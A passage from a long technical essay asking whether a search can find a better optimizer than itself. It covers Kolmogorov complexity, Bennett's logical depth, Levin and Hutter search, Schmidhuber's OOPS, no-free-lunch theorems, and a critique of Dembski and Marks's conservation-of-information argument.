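In the essay, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates an artificial biology. It runs a competition among 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and prints the highest scorer. The winner can be no more complex than the program's code, give or take a constant, even if it is far more intricate than the organisms the simulation started with. A few million random changes would raise the winner's complexity, because an exact description would have to list them all, but nobody would expect them to help it win.

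A commenter on *Contra Anton* gives the more everyday example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores 100 measured points and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. Suppose each point consists of two 20-bit numbers, and measurement error makes the last five bits of each number random. The first program then contains about 1,000 bits of incompressible noise. The second is more accurate and also simpler, since it needs only five numbers, or 100 bits, plus a formula.

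The post itself makes this argument about predictors in general. An ideal reasoner needs only a prior, such as Solomonoff's, and a way to approximate it, and neither takes a very large program. A full description of a worse reasoner's behaviour has to include which mistakes it makes and when, so a worse reasoner can be arbitrarily complex and still predict less well than the ideal one.

Troynikov's argument can be repaired by assuming that the first program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any program that predicts better must then be at least as complex, because a simpler one would be a shorter way to predict at least as well as the first. If its complexity exceeds the first program's by more than a constant, the first program can't output it. One commenter thinks Troynikov had this assumption in mind. Another replied that the first version of an AI system, written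 by people, is very unlikely to be the shortest program at its level, and that its successor may not be either. That seems right, because ordinary software contains a lot of code that contributes nothing to its performance, and a search can remove that code or replace it with something better without making the program more complex.

A program can also get better by becoming faster. If Ashby's chess machine runs as a closed search, the descriptions of its player after ten rounds and its player after 10 million differ only in the number of rounds, and 10 million takes at most about 33 bits to write. The later player may still be far stronger in a game against the clock. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, makes a similar point about hardware. A billion personal computers are probably not much more complex than one, because describing them only requires describing one and giving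 the number of copies, but they can do far more work.

Yudkowsky gives an extreme example. Suppose a 400-bit program, running on a computer with unlimited memory, simulates an entire universe in which intelligent life evolves, studies its surroundings and builds a civilisation that spans galaxies. The whole civilisation has a complexity of 400 bits, far less than the programmer's, yet it would be much better at mathematics than the programmer. The example needs more computing power than anyone will ever have, so it shows only that low complexity doesn't rule out great capability. Yudkowsky accepts that the ceiling exists. For example, a closed mind shouldn't be able to work out the longest time that a halting Turing machine with 100 states can run. But he places the ceiling at the level of a civilisation like the simulated one, and adds that a mind running on a laptop might be more limited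 in practice.

A closed search does lack information about the particular world it is in. Yudkowsky argues that looking at the stars teaches a mind little mathematics that it couldn't learn by simulating a universe of its own, but does help it find out where it is. This matters for the route company. Suppose a city has 5,000 one-way streets whose directions follow no pattern. A map of them takes about 5,000 bits, and a closed search with a complexity of 2,000 bits cannot output it, however well it reasons. The search could still find a better general method for searching maps, which the company can then use on a map it supplies. As McCabe says, any real device receives very complex input anyway.

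Closed loops can fail for reasons other than low complexity. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models that repeatedly learn to match the distribution of their own output degenerate without a lasting signal from outside. This result doesn't obviously apply to a closed search that plays its candidates against each other by the rules of chess, since such a search keeps the winners instead of imitating its latest output.

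### What can grow in a closed search

Kolmogorov complexity can't measure what increases as the simulated organisms evolve or the chess player improves. The physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett has argued that this quantity, also called algorithmic information, is best thought of as a measure of randomness. He observes in *Complexity in the Universe* that coin tosses have the most of it and are among the least organised things. An organised object of the same length has less, because its function restricts what it can be. The information in a genome is largely a record of "frozen accidents", choices that evolution could just as well have made differently.

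A closed search can output something far more complex than itself if complexity is measured with a time limit. Suppose a short program runs every program shorter than a million bits for a trillion steps each, and then prints the first million-bit string that none of them printed. Such a string exists because there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 strings of that length and fewer programs than that. The string has very low Kolmogorov complexity, since the short program outputs it, but any program that prints it within a trillion steps must be at least a million bits long.

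Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that take time into account, because flipping a predictor's guess takes almost no computation. But the construction shows that the bound on what a search can output does not hold for those measures. The ceiling on prediction derived above therefore limits what a found program can do with unlimited time, but not what it can do in a tenth of a second.

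*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning. The usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and for that observer a fixed computation can never add information. The paper proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The measure excludes whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudo-random generator. By this measure, computation can create information, and a trained model can be a more complex program than the process that generated its data. Chess illustrates how this could happen, since its rules fit on a page but a program that must choose good moves quickly needs to contain much more than the rules.

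Bennett's own measure, logical depth, is the number of steps it plausibly took to produce an object. His essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines it with two numbers, d and s. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is longer than it needs to be by at least s bits. If you think of a program as an explanation of its output, those extra bits are arbitrary assumptions, and every quick explanation of a deep object needs a lot of them.

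Bennett gives an equivalent description in terms of programs typed at random. Take t as a number of steps. A string is t-deep with about 20 bits of confidence if, among the random programs that print it, the share that finish within t steps is below one in a million, with each program weighted by its chance of being typed. A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because the best way to produce it is to copy it out, which is quick. The second million digits of pi might be deep, since they look random but come from a short program that has to run for many steps, though nobody had proved this when Bennett wrote.

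Unlike complexity, depth can grow in a closed system, but only slowly. Bennett's slow growth law states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A shallow string has a quick program with few arbitrary assumptions. Adding a fast process that turns the string into something else gives a quick program for the result, again with few arbitrary assumptions, so the result is shallow as well. The law holds only up to a polynomial slack in the number of steps and a small loss of confidence.

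In *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, Bienvenu and Porter (2024) give a short modern proof for infinite sequences. They call a sequence strongly deep if, under every computable time limit, the time-limited complexity of its opening stretches exceeds their ordinary complexity by an amount that grows without bound. They show that if a strongly deep sequence can be computed from another sequence within a computable time limit, the other sequence must be strongly deep too. They also prove that a program with a source of random bits has zero probability of computing a strongly deep sequence. A closed search can't produce one either, because no computable sequence is strongly deep. It can build up only the finite kind of depth, which is a number of steps.

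Random events aren't essential for this. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the history of the Earth with the output of a pseudo-random generator. The plants and animals of this substitute Earth would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but they would be about as deep as ours. Copying adds almost no depth. A flask of nutrient solution gains a lot of depth when a single bacterium falls in, but very little more as the bacterium multiplies. De Blanc's machines, which only raise their model numbers, also gain hardly any.

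Depth is not the same as capability. A fossil is deep because a long evolution produced it, but it does nothing, while the formula for the ball's path is useful and probably shallow. A closer match to capability is what Bennett's essay calls a "wise" object, which is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow once you have it. A table of answers to the halting problem would be an example, if someone could obtain one. Chaitin's omega, a number whose digits encode the same answers, is exponentially more compact, but extracting the answers takes extremely long, and omega is random and shallow.

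Omega and the table both contain the information, but only the table lets us use it in time. A route planner that took weeks to find and answers in a tenth of a second is useful in the same way, on a much smaller scale, because the search did some of the work in advance. If the planner is also deep, the slow growth law implies that no fast search could have found it from a shallow start, except by luck.

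## The argument that a search already contains whatever it can find

One objection holds that a search is at least as capable as any program it finds, even when the search takes weeks to find a planner that answers in a tenth of a second and so seems more capable. Call the company's search S and the planner A. Anyone who has S can write a program that runs S and then gives the trip to whatever program S finds. This program solves every trip that A solves, and it is hardly longer than S because it needs only an extra instruction to run the result. The objection concludes that anyone with S could already do whatever A does, so A is no more capable than S.

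This assumes that S would find A again. A closed search would, because it does the same thing every time. An open search may find a different planner on its next run, or none, so the new program has A's abilities only with some probability. The new program also differs slightly from S, which outputs planners but cannot plan a trip itself. But the difference is only one extra instruction, and a search that tries every program is certain to reach A.

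### Levin search

The mathematician Leonid Levin published this procedure in 1973. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he recalls noticing that the ideas behind Kolmogorov complexity also give a search method that no other method can beat by more than a constant factor. Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract but let Levin include it in a paper on search problems. Levin submitted that paper and several others in 1972, after friends warned him that his troubles with the communist authorities might soon stop him from publishing.

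Levin search works on any problem that has a verifier, a quick way to check a proposed answer. For example, it is hard to find two large primes from their product but easy to multiply them and compare. The search uses programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. In round k, it runs every program of up to k bits on the problem from the start, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(k−ℓ) steps to produce and check its answer. The search outputs the first answer that passes the check, then stops.

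| Round | Steps for a 2-bit program | Steps for a 5-bit program | Steps for a 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | none |
| 10 | 256 | 32 | 1 |
| 15 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 32 |

The search gives a program half as much running time for each extra bit of length, and doubles every program's time in each new round. Levin describes the same order with a single number, the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. This number is 60 for both a 40-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps and a 50-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps. The search reaches answers in order of this number, lowest first.

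Now suppose that some program A of L bits solves the problem in T_A steps, including the check. However clever A is, Levin search needs at most

T ≤ 2^L · T_A

steps. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the bound in this form and remark that such a general solver sounds too good to be true, as if it must violate some no-free-lunch theorem.

To prove this, suppose first that the computer runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of its steps. These shares add up to at most 1, because each is the chance that a sequence of coin flips begins with that program, and a sequence can begin with only one program since no program is the beginning of another. Program A has a share of 2^(−L), so by the time the computer has done 2^L · T_A steps in total, A has had its T_A steps and the search is over.

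The rounds are a practical way of doing this, since no computer can start infinitely many programs at once. By the same reasoning about shares, round k takes at most 2^k steps. A finishes in the first round that gives it at least T_A steps, and that round takes fewer than 2 · 2^L · T_A steps. Each round's limit is at least twice the previous one's, so the earlier rounds at most double the total. Using rounds therefore multiplies the number of steps by at most a further factor of 4, apart from the overhead of simulating one machine on another.

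The factor 2^L depends on the length of A but not on the problem. If A solves larger problems in time proportional to the square of their size, then so does Levin search. But suppose that A is 40 bits long, the length of five characters of text, and takes a million steps, or a millisecond on a computer that does a billion steps a second. 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹², so Levin search could take 35 years, or up to four times as long if it works in rounds. For the 2,000-bit maze program from earlier, the factor would be about 10⁶⁰².

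### An algorithm that Levin search had already matched

A result from October 2026 shows how much this constant hides. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", with up to three terms each. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term. Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the list, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the Exponential Time Hypothesis, introduced in 1999, which held that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

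AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. 2^o(n) means that the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

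For formulas that have a solution, Levin search had run in 2^o(n) time since 1973. The new algorithm counts solutions, and a counter is easily turned into a program that finds one. The program sets the first variable to true and counts the solutions that remain. If there are none, it sets the variable to false. It then does the same for each of the other variables. This takes at most n counts, so the running time is still 2^o(n). The program has some fixed length L, and Levin search takes at most 2^L times as long, up to the small factor for working in rounds. Since 2^L doesn't depend on n, Levin search also runs in 2^o(n). Nobody knew this before October, because Levin's theorem only bounds his search's running time relative to that of other programs, and nobody had analysed a program that was fast enough.

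Levin search never stops on formulas without a solution, because no answer passes the check. Running exhaustive search alongside it would settle those cases, but that takes about 2ⁿ steps. The new algorithm handles formulas both with and without solutions.

The constant made Levin's version useless. If the program takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, then 2^L is about 10³⁰¹⁰, and the program is probably longer than that, since the algorithm takes a research paper to describe. The Claude model found the algorithm with 14 million tokens, which is only about 10²² steps even at a million billion computing steps per token. This leaves out the computation used to train the model, but no training run comes anywhere near 10³⁰¹⁰ steps.

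The new algorithms are useless in practice too, though for a different reason. OpenAI's running time, as Fortnow gives it, has an exponent of the order of n · log log n / √(log n). With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, this equals n when n is 65,536, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying every choice. At 2¹⁰⁰ variables, more than any computer could store, the exponent is still about 0.66n. The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For Anthropic's algorithm, Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that the proved bound beats the best earlier methods only from about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. His improvements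 lower this threshold to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. He also proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, calls such methods "galactic algorithms" because their running times are too long to be usable in our universe. He traces the problem to 1965, when the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted to explain why his new way of pairing up the points of a network was better than listing every possible pairing. Both methods give the right answer, so Edmonds used the word "good" for the quality that only his had.

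### Right about range, wrong about speed

The objection that a search already contains its output rests on a similar mistake, which is to confuse a correct method with a good one. The objection is right about which problems a search can solve given unlimited time, because "search, then run A" solves everything that A solves, and Levin search solves every checkable problem that has an answer.

But the objection fails when capability is measured per unit of resources. The planner returns a good route in a tenth of a second, while in that time the combined program has barely started searching for a planner. The two are equally capable only if the comparison leaves out the weeks of searching.

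Yudkowsky replies with the example of Einstein's mother. She produced a great physicist, but it doesn't follow that she was one. A defender of the objection could say that she was able to answer physics questions by having a son and asking him. Einstein was born in 1879 and published special relativity in 1905, so this method took 26 years, and most parents who tried it would have got no answer. People judge how good someone is at physics by what that person can do with a problem now, and it seems reasonable to judge programs the same way.

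Having a program on a list is also different from knowing which entry it is. A routine only a few lines long can print every string of 10,000 bits, including the 3-SAT program and about 10³⁰¹⁰ other strings. Picking out the right string takes up to 10,000 bits of information, and each missing bit doubles the running time of Levin search.

### Whether the constant could be small

Levin doesn't think the constants have to be enormous. He observes that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove theorems that nothing in their evolution prepared them for. He concludes that we must have a built-in way of guessing that is efficient and fairly universal. Whether a machine could do as well depends on the language it writes its programs in, since every bit the language wastes doubles the search time. He suspects people have an unusually economical language of this kind, because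 they largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, though he calls this "just a feeling".

The choice of language matters far more for Levin search than for Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the language shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but in Levin search that constant goes into the exponent of the running time. A language that makes the useful program 30 bits shorter makes the search about a billion times faster.

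However, Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, observes that no language can keep the slowdown polynomial in the program's length for every program unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. For any satisfiable formula with 200 variables, a program of a little over 200 bits can print a solution. If the slowdown were polynomial in the program's length, the search would reach this program quickly, and it could do the same for satisfiable formulas of any size.

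Oded Goldreich, another complexity theorist, defends Levin in comments published under the same title as Trevisan's paper. He points out that people complain about the overhead only once they have understood the proof, and that before then they would probably have called the theorem plainly wrong. This is a fair defence of the mathematics. It also explains why the containment argument can seem so strong, since it is surprising that one fixed procedure can match every other up to a constant, and easy to forget the constant.

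### Paying for the search once

A search for a program can be worth its cost even if it is slower than solving a single problem directly. Suppose the search costs C seconds, the found program takes T_A seconds per problem, and the direct method takes T_D. The search has paid for itself after

N = C / (T_D − T_A)

problems. Say the route company's search took three weeks, or about 1.8 million seconds. The planner needs 0.1 seconds to return one of the 16 best routes out of 2²⁰. Checking 1,000 routes a second, trial and error would need about a minute, on average, to come across a route as good. The planner therefore saves a minute per trip and pays for itself after about 30,000 trips. A company with only 1,000 customers a year should not have bothered, but a busy one would reach this number in days.

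The combined program, "search, then run A", benefits only if it keeps A. If it starts afresh with each trip, it repeats the three-week search every time. If it stores A, then from the second trip onwards it is just running A, at A's speed.

Reuse also requires the search to find a reusable method, which solving one problem doesn't guarantee. Suppose Levin search gets a 3-SAT formula with 200 variables. A general 3-SAT program might be 10,000 bits long, but a program that just prints the solution needs little more than 200. Leaving running times aside, the search reaches the printed solution about 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times sooner. It then stops with a correct answer but hasn't found a method it can use on the next formula, so it has to start again.

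Testing each candidate on many problems at once changes this. If a program has to solve 100 formulas with 200 variables each, storing the solutions takes 20,000 bits, so the search may favor the general program, which takes 10,000, depending on how long it runs. A planner likewise beats the stored table of routes once there are enough trips. But even then, the search may find a program that isn't general. If making every variable true happens to satisfy all 100 formulas, the search will find the program that does so, which fails on any formula that needs a different assignment.

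Getting a general program this way also slows Levin search by a factor of about 2^10,000 instead of 2^200. The company's process can avoid such a slowdown because it builds on partial successes, while Levin search makes no use of a program that nearly works. Levin search doesn't assume that good programs resemble each other, so its guarantee covers every checkable problem, but it also can't exploit the resemblance when there is one.

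### From a multiplier to a one-off cost

Marcus Hutter, who worked with Legg on the formula for universal intelligence, found an algorithm that removes the factor 2^L from the running time on large problems. *Levin search* (2017), a blog post, quotes his description of the algorithm as the fastest possible on large inputs "apart from a factor 5 in computation time", under certain conditions on what is provable. The algorithm needs an exact definition of the function to compute, such as a slow program that computes it, rather than a verifier for the answers. It then looks for a faster program that provably computes the same function.

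The algorithm does three jobs in parallel:

- It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, one after another. Whenever a proof shows that some program p computes the right function within a time limit t, which may depend on the input, it adds p and t to a list.
- It works out the time limits on the list for the input at hand, giving shorter entries more time, as in Levin search, and keeps track of which program has the lowest limit.
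- It runs the program that currently looks fastest, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, and switches when a faster one turns up.

The last job gets 80 percent of the computer's time. Restarting with doubled limits can waste up to a factor of 4, and 4 divided by 0.8 gives the 5. For any program p that has the required proofs, the total time on an input x is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to work out t(x)) + c

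where d and c depend on p but not on x. The constant c covers the search for the proof and grows exponentially with the proof's length. If the shortest proof takes 100,000 bits, c is at least of the order of 10³⁰¹⁰³ steps. The algorithm spends this time looking for a proof, however small the problem is.

This strengthens the containment argument considerably. With Levin search, the program found can be up to 2^L times faster than the search itself on problems of every size. With Hutter's algorithm, it is only about 5 times faster on problems so large that c no longer matters, provided that the time limit can be computed quickly. When counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find a proof like the ones from October 2026 and switch to the program it describes. It would also handle formulas without a solution, because the proof guarantees that the program's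 answer is correct.

For any problem anyone might actually pose, though, the one-off overhead is as impractically large as the multiplier. The condition on proofs also excludes fast programs whose speed no one can prove. The route company's planner is probably one of these, since the only evidence for it is its record on 500 trips.

### Learning from earlier problems

Hutter's algorithm and Levin search both solve each problem without using solutions to earlier ones. Solomonoff saw in the 1980s that a solver could do better by remembering those solutions. If they contain useful parts, a new program can refer to those parts instead of repeating them in full, so it becomes shorter and Levin search reaches it sooner.

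Jürgen Schmidhuber built the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) on this idea in the early 2000s. It receives problems in a fixed order and stores each program that works. Later candidates can call the stored programs or copy and edit parts of them. OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and half on new programs, which have to solve all the problems so far. If an old 300-bit routine is available under a 10-bit name, a program that uses it once is 290 bits shorter, and the search reaches it up to 2²⁹⁰ times sooner. If the old programs don't help, the time spent extending them is wasted, and the search takes about twice as long.

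Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has 2³⁰ − 1 moves, more than a billion. OOPS first learned a much easier task, producing strings with some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. What it learned helped it find a program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. The search got faster by using its own earlier finds, although Schmidhuber gave it outside information by choosing the tasks and their order.

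Achille and Soatto put a number on how much past data can help. For a problem with a verifier, they point out, data cannot make a universal solver more accurate. It could prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs, without having studied any mathematics. What it can learn is how to get there sooner. If D is the data from earlier problems and h is the solution to a new one, including the steps that lead to it, then for the best possible use of the data

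log speed-up = I(h : D)

The right-hand side is the algorithmic mutual information between h and D. Apart from small terms, it equals K(h) − K(h given D), the number of bits by which being given D shortens the shortest description of h.

If earlier solutions make it possible to write the 40-bit program that solves a problem in a millisecond in only 25 bits, the data supply the other 15. Levin search is then 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times faster, and takes about nine hours instead of 35 years. With 40 shared bits it would take only a millisecond, because the data would already contain the program. Since K is not computable, the equation limits what learning can achieve but doesn't provide a method for achieving it.

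Another of their theorems shows that if a process q generates both the past data and the new tasks, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q), the complexity of q. A source that takes 20 bits to describe can therefore never yield a speed-up of more than about a million, however much data it produces. If the data come from the universal prior, there is nothing to learn. Achille and Soatto stress that this goes against the usual view that simplicity helps learning, since the greatest speed-ups require a complex source.

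Together with the bound from the previous section, this theorem limits the speed-up in closed searches that make up their own practice problems. The source of the problems can't be much more complex than the search's starting code, so the logarithm of the speed-up can't be much greater than that code's complexity. As before, the limit is too high to matter in most cases. For a search with 2 million bits of starting code, it is a factor of about 2 to the power of 2 million.

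Real text seems to be complex enough that the shared information keeps growing with the amount of data. Achille and Soatto assume that two samples of n tokens share information in proportion to n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. For a solution that takes T_h steps, they derive

log speed-up = T_h^β − β · T_h / n^(1−β)

For example, let β be one half and let the solution take 10,000 steps. Training on 10,000 tokens then gives 50 bits of speed-up, training on a million gives 95, and training on a hundred million gives 99.5. The gain for this solution can never exceed 100 bits, so nearly all of it comes early. Longer solutions have a higher limit and need more data to approach it.

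If time doesn't count, a solver gains nothing by learning any of this. Achille and Soatto warn that large models with access to a reward signal could become "savants", which find answers by brute force and have no methods that carry over to other problems. Accuracy would still rise steadily with model size, so they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation instead. They also prove that any system that minimizes its time must learn at least as many bits from past data as the logarithm of its speed-up. If the data share no information with the new problem, I(h : D) is zero and past experience gives no speed-up.

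## The no-free-lunch argument and the cost of finding a good search

The no-free-lunch theorem sets a broader limit than the one on learning from past problems. It states that all searches perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, no matter how they use what they have already seen. If no optimizer is better than any other by this measure, a search process can hardly find one better than itself.

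Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for searches that know nothing about a problem except the values they have looked up. There is a finite set of options, and a problem f gives each option a value from some finite set. The search looks at one option at a time. It can use all the values seen so far to decide where to look next, but it never looks at the same option twice. Let d be a particular sequence of m values. For any two searches a and b,

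Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that search a obtains the values d in its first m evaluations of problem f, and both sums run over every possible problem. Each sequence of values therefore occurs equally often for both searches. Any score that depends only on those values, such as the best one so far, has the same average for both. The theorem also holds for searches that make random choices.

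The smallest interesting case has three points, each with the value 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. Suppose the aim is to find a 1. Wherever the search looks first, four of the eight problems have a 1 there. Of the other four, two have a 1 at whichever point the search tries next. Of the last two, one has a 1 at the remaining point and the other has no 1 at all. So every search has succeeded on four problems after one look, six after two and seven after three.

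The general proof works the same way. If there are n options, each with one of k possible values, then checking a new option divides the problems that are still possible into k equal groups, whichever option the search chooses. After m checks, every possible sequence of observed values fits exactly k^(n−m) problems. So a search for the highest value that always climbs does no better, averaged over all problems, than one that always descends.

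### Gains on some problems and losses on others

The eight problems can also show how one search beats another. Call a problem smooth if the values change at most once from left to right, as in 011 or 000. Six of the eight are smooth, and the other two are 101 and 010. Consider two searches that both look at the left end first, after which one looks at the right end and the other at the middle.

| Search | Finds a 1 in two looks, smooth problems | Finds a 1 in two looks, other problems | Total |
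|---|---|---|---|
| Left end, then right end | 5 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Left end, then middle | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 |

When a search finds a 0 at the left end of a smooth problem, the right end is the better place to look next, because the middle is more likely to be 0 as well. A search that uses this fact solves one more of the smooth problems and one fewer of the others.

Igel and Toussaint proved in 2004 that all searches perform equally well on average, by every measure, only if problems that have the same values in a different order are equally likely. For example, if 011 comes up more often than 101, some search has an advantage by some measure. Few real sources of problems are likely to meet this condition exactly.

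But Wolpert and Macready point out that knowing a problem has structure isn't enough to choose a search. Someone who knows only that the three values follow some pattern has no reason to prefer the right end to the middle, because the values might alternate. They show that the searches again perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. They also warn against judging a search by its results on a few sample problems, since it may do worse than chance on others.

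The theorem counts the number of points a program looks at and ignores how long that takes. A program that looks at two points in the time another needs for one will find a 1 in six of the eight problems, while the slower program will find one in four. So even if every problem were equally likely, a search process could find an optimizer that is more capable per unit of time by finding a faster one.

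### The search for a search

For a search to do better than chance with the same number of looks, it has to suit the problem. William Dembski, a mathematician, and Robert Marks, an engineer, tried to calculate what finding such a search costs. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, argue that any search does only as well as random search on average unless it uses information about the problem. In their terms, a blind search succeeds with some small probability p, and an assisted search succeeds with probability q. The difference in bits is the active information:

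active information = log₂(q/p)

*The Search for a Search* treats finding the assisted search as another search problem. It describes each search by its probability of ending at each option, and proves that all such searches perform, on average, exactly as well as blind search.

This average limits how common good searches can be. Let r be the fraction of searches that succeed with probability q or more. They contribute at least r · q to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero, so

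r · q ≤ p, and therefore r ≤ p/q

If a blind guess has a one in a million chance of success (p), and a good enough search must succeed at least half the time (q), then at most two searches in a million are good enough. Finding one of them takes at least 19 bits of selection. A search that just meets the threshold still fails half the time, which accounts for the last of the 20 bits the original problem required. Someone who picks a search at random and runs it once has a one in a million chance of success, the same as a blind guess.

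Dembski illustrates this with a die in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (2012), an article on the site Evolution News & Views. A roll gives a six with probability 1/6. The die is then replaced by six machines, each of which delivers a different number half the time and each of the other five numbers one time in ten. Dembski multiplies the 1/6 chance of picking the machine that delivers a six half the time by that machine's 1/2 chance of delivering one. He gets 1/12 and concludes that searching for a machine has lowered the chance of a six. But this leaves out the other five machines, which also deliver a six one time in ten. They add 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12, so the total is 1/6, the same as with the die.

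*The Search for a Search* contains a similar remark, that searches based on unfounded assumptions do worse than random search on average. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012), a blog post, calls this surprising, because a no-free-lunch result should make the two equally good. The remark is true only of the average active information, which is an average of logarithms. Suppose there are two equally likely targets, and a search finds one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It succeeds half the time, the same as random search, but its active information is 0.85 bits for one target and −2.32 bits for the other, an average of −0.74 bits.

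The same paper derives a far higher cost for finding a good search. If there is one target among K options, and every way of spreading probability over the options counts equally, the fraction of searches that succeed with probability q or more is

(1 − q)^(K−1)

For a million options and q of one half, about one search in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ qualifies, so finding one takes 999,999 bits rather than 19. The figure is this large because of how searches are counted. Nearly all ways of distributing probability over a million options spread it thinly, so hardly any put half of it on one option.

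In Dembski's own example of treasure maps, finding a good search takes much less information. Suppose there are a million maps of an island, each with a cross at a different spot. One map always leads to the treasure, so picking it takes 20 bits, the same as picking the right spot. The average success rate is one in a million whether the choice is among these maps or among all possible probability distributions, and the bound p/q holds in both cases. The higher figure applies only to a search process that chooses among all possible distributions, and I don't know of any that does.

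Dembski and Marks use their results to argue for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains features of life that unguided processes cannot. They deny that evolution can create information from scratch, though a passage quoted in *No Evo Challenge from Dembski* shows that they don't dispute that all organisms share a common ancestor, or even that natural selection may be the main mechanism of evolution. On their view, if evolution is likely to find working organisms, something must have supplied the active information, and whatever supplied it needed a source too. Marks concludes that the chain must end with an intelligent designer. Dembski's *Nature's Missing Law of Information* presents the 2025 version of the argument as a law of nature like the second law of thermodynamics.

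### Whether the averages describe the world

Biologists and mathematicians have mostly accepted the theorems and rejected what Dembski and Marks infer from them. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), the biologist Joe Felsenstein defends an analysis he wrote with Tom English. He argues that evolution does better than the average search partly because the average includes many "downright crazy searches", which ignore fitness or even prefer less fit organisms. Most of these searches become impossible once organisms reproduce and their genes affect how many of their offspring survive.

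Felsenstein's other reason is that, in physics, things that are far apart usually affect each other only weakly. Many genes therefore don't interact strongly, and a small change to the genes usually makes only a small difference to fitness. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar objection to the uniform average. He argues that if every assignment of fitness to genomes were equally likely, changing a single letter of a healthy animal's DNA would be as dangerous as replacing all of it with random letters.

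A row of 20 switches shows how much smoothness can help a search. The row has 2²⁰ possible settings, about a million, and only one is right. Suppose that each setting's score is the number of switches in the right position. A search can start at any setting, flip each switch in turn and keep the flips that raise the score. It is certain to find the right setting by checking at most 21 settings. If the same scores were scattered over the settings at random, checking 21 settings would find the right one with a probability of only about 1 in 50,000. The smooth scores provide 15.6 bits of active information by Dembski and Marks's measure.

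The flipping search also works whichever setting is right, as long as scores are smooth, so it doesn't have to be found again for each new target. It is like a metal detector, which can find any treasure that is metal and not buried too deep, rather than a map to one treasure. Dembski could still ask why scores are smooth, but that is a question about the world the search works in, not the search itself.

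Winston Ewert, who has written with Dembski and Marks, partly agrees with Felsenstein. In a reply quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), he accepts that weak long-range interactions should make fitness somewhat smoother than chance would, and that this provides some active information. He and Felsenstein still disagree about whether it is enough. A later section covers the separate calculation of how much information selection can supply in biology.

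According to an earlier article on the site, *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), Dembski and Marks's work suggests that the information is already present in how fitness varies between neighbouring genotypes, and that natural selection transfers it to the genome. A search process that can draw information from its surroundings and store it in a program can therefore produce a better optimizer than itself, whether or not the surroundings had a designer.

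Dembski is right, though, that some demonstrations build the answer into the scoring. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins described a program that starts with random letters and evolves the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It scores each string by how many letters match that line, so the programmer must already know the answer. The route company's test is different because anyone can measure how long a trip takes without knowing the quickest route.

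### The free lunch under the universal prior

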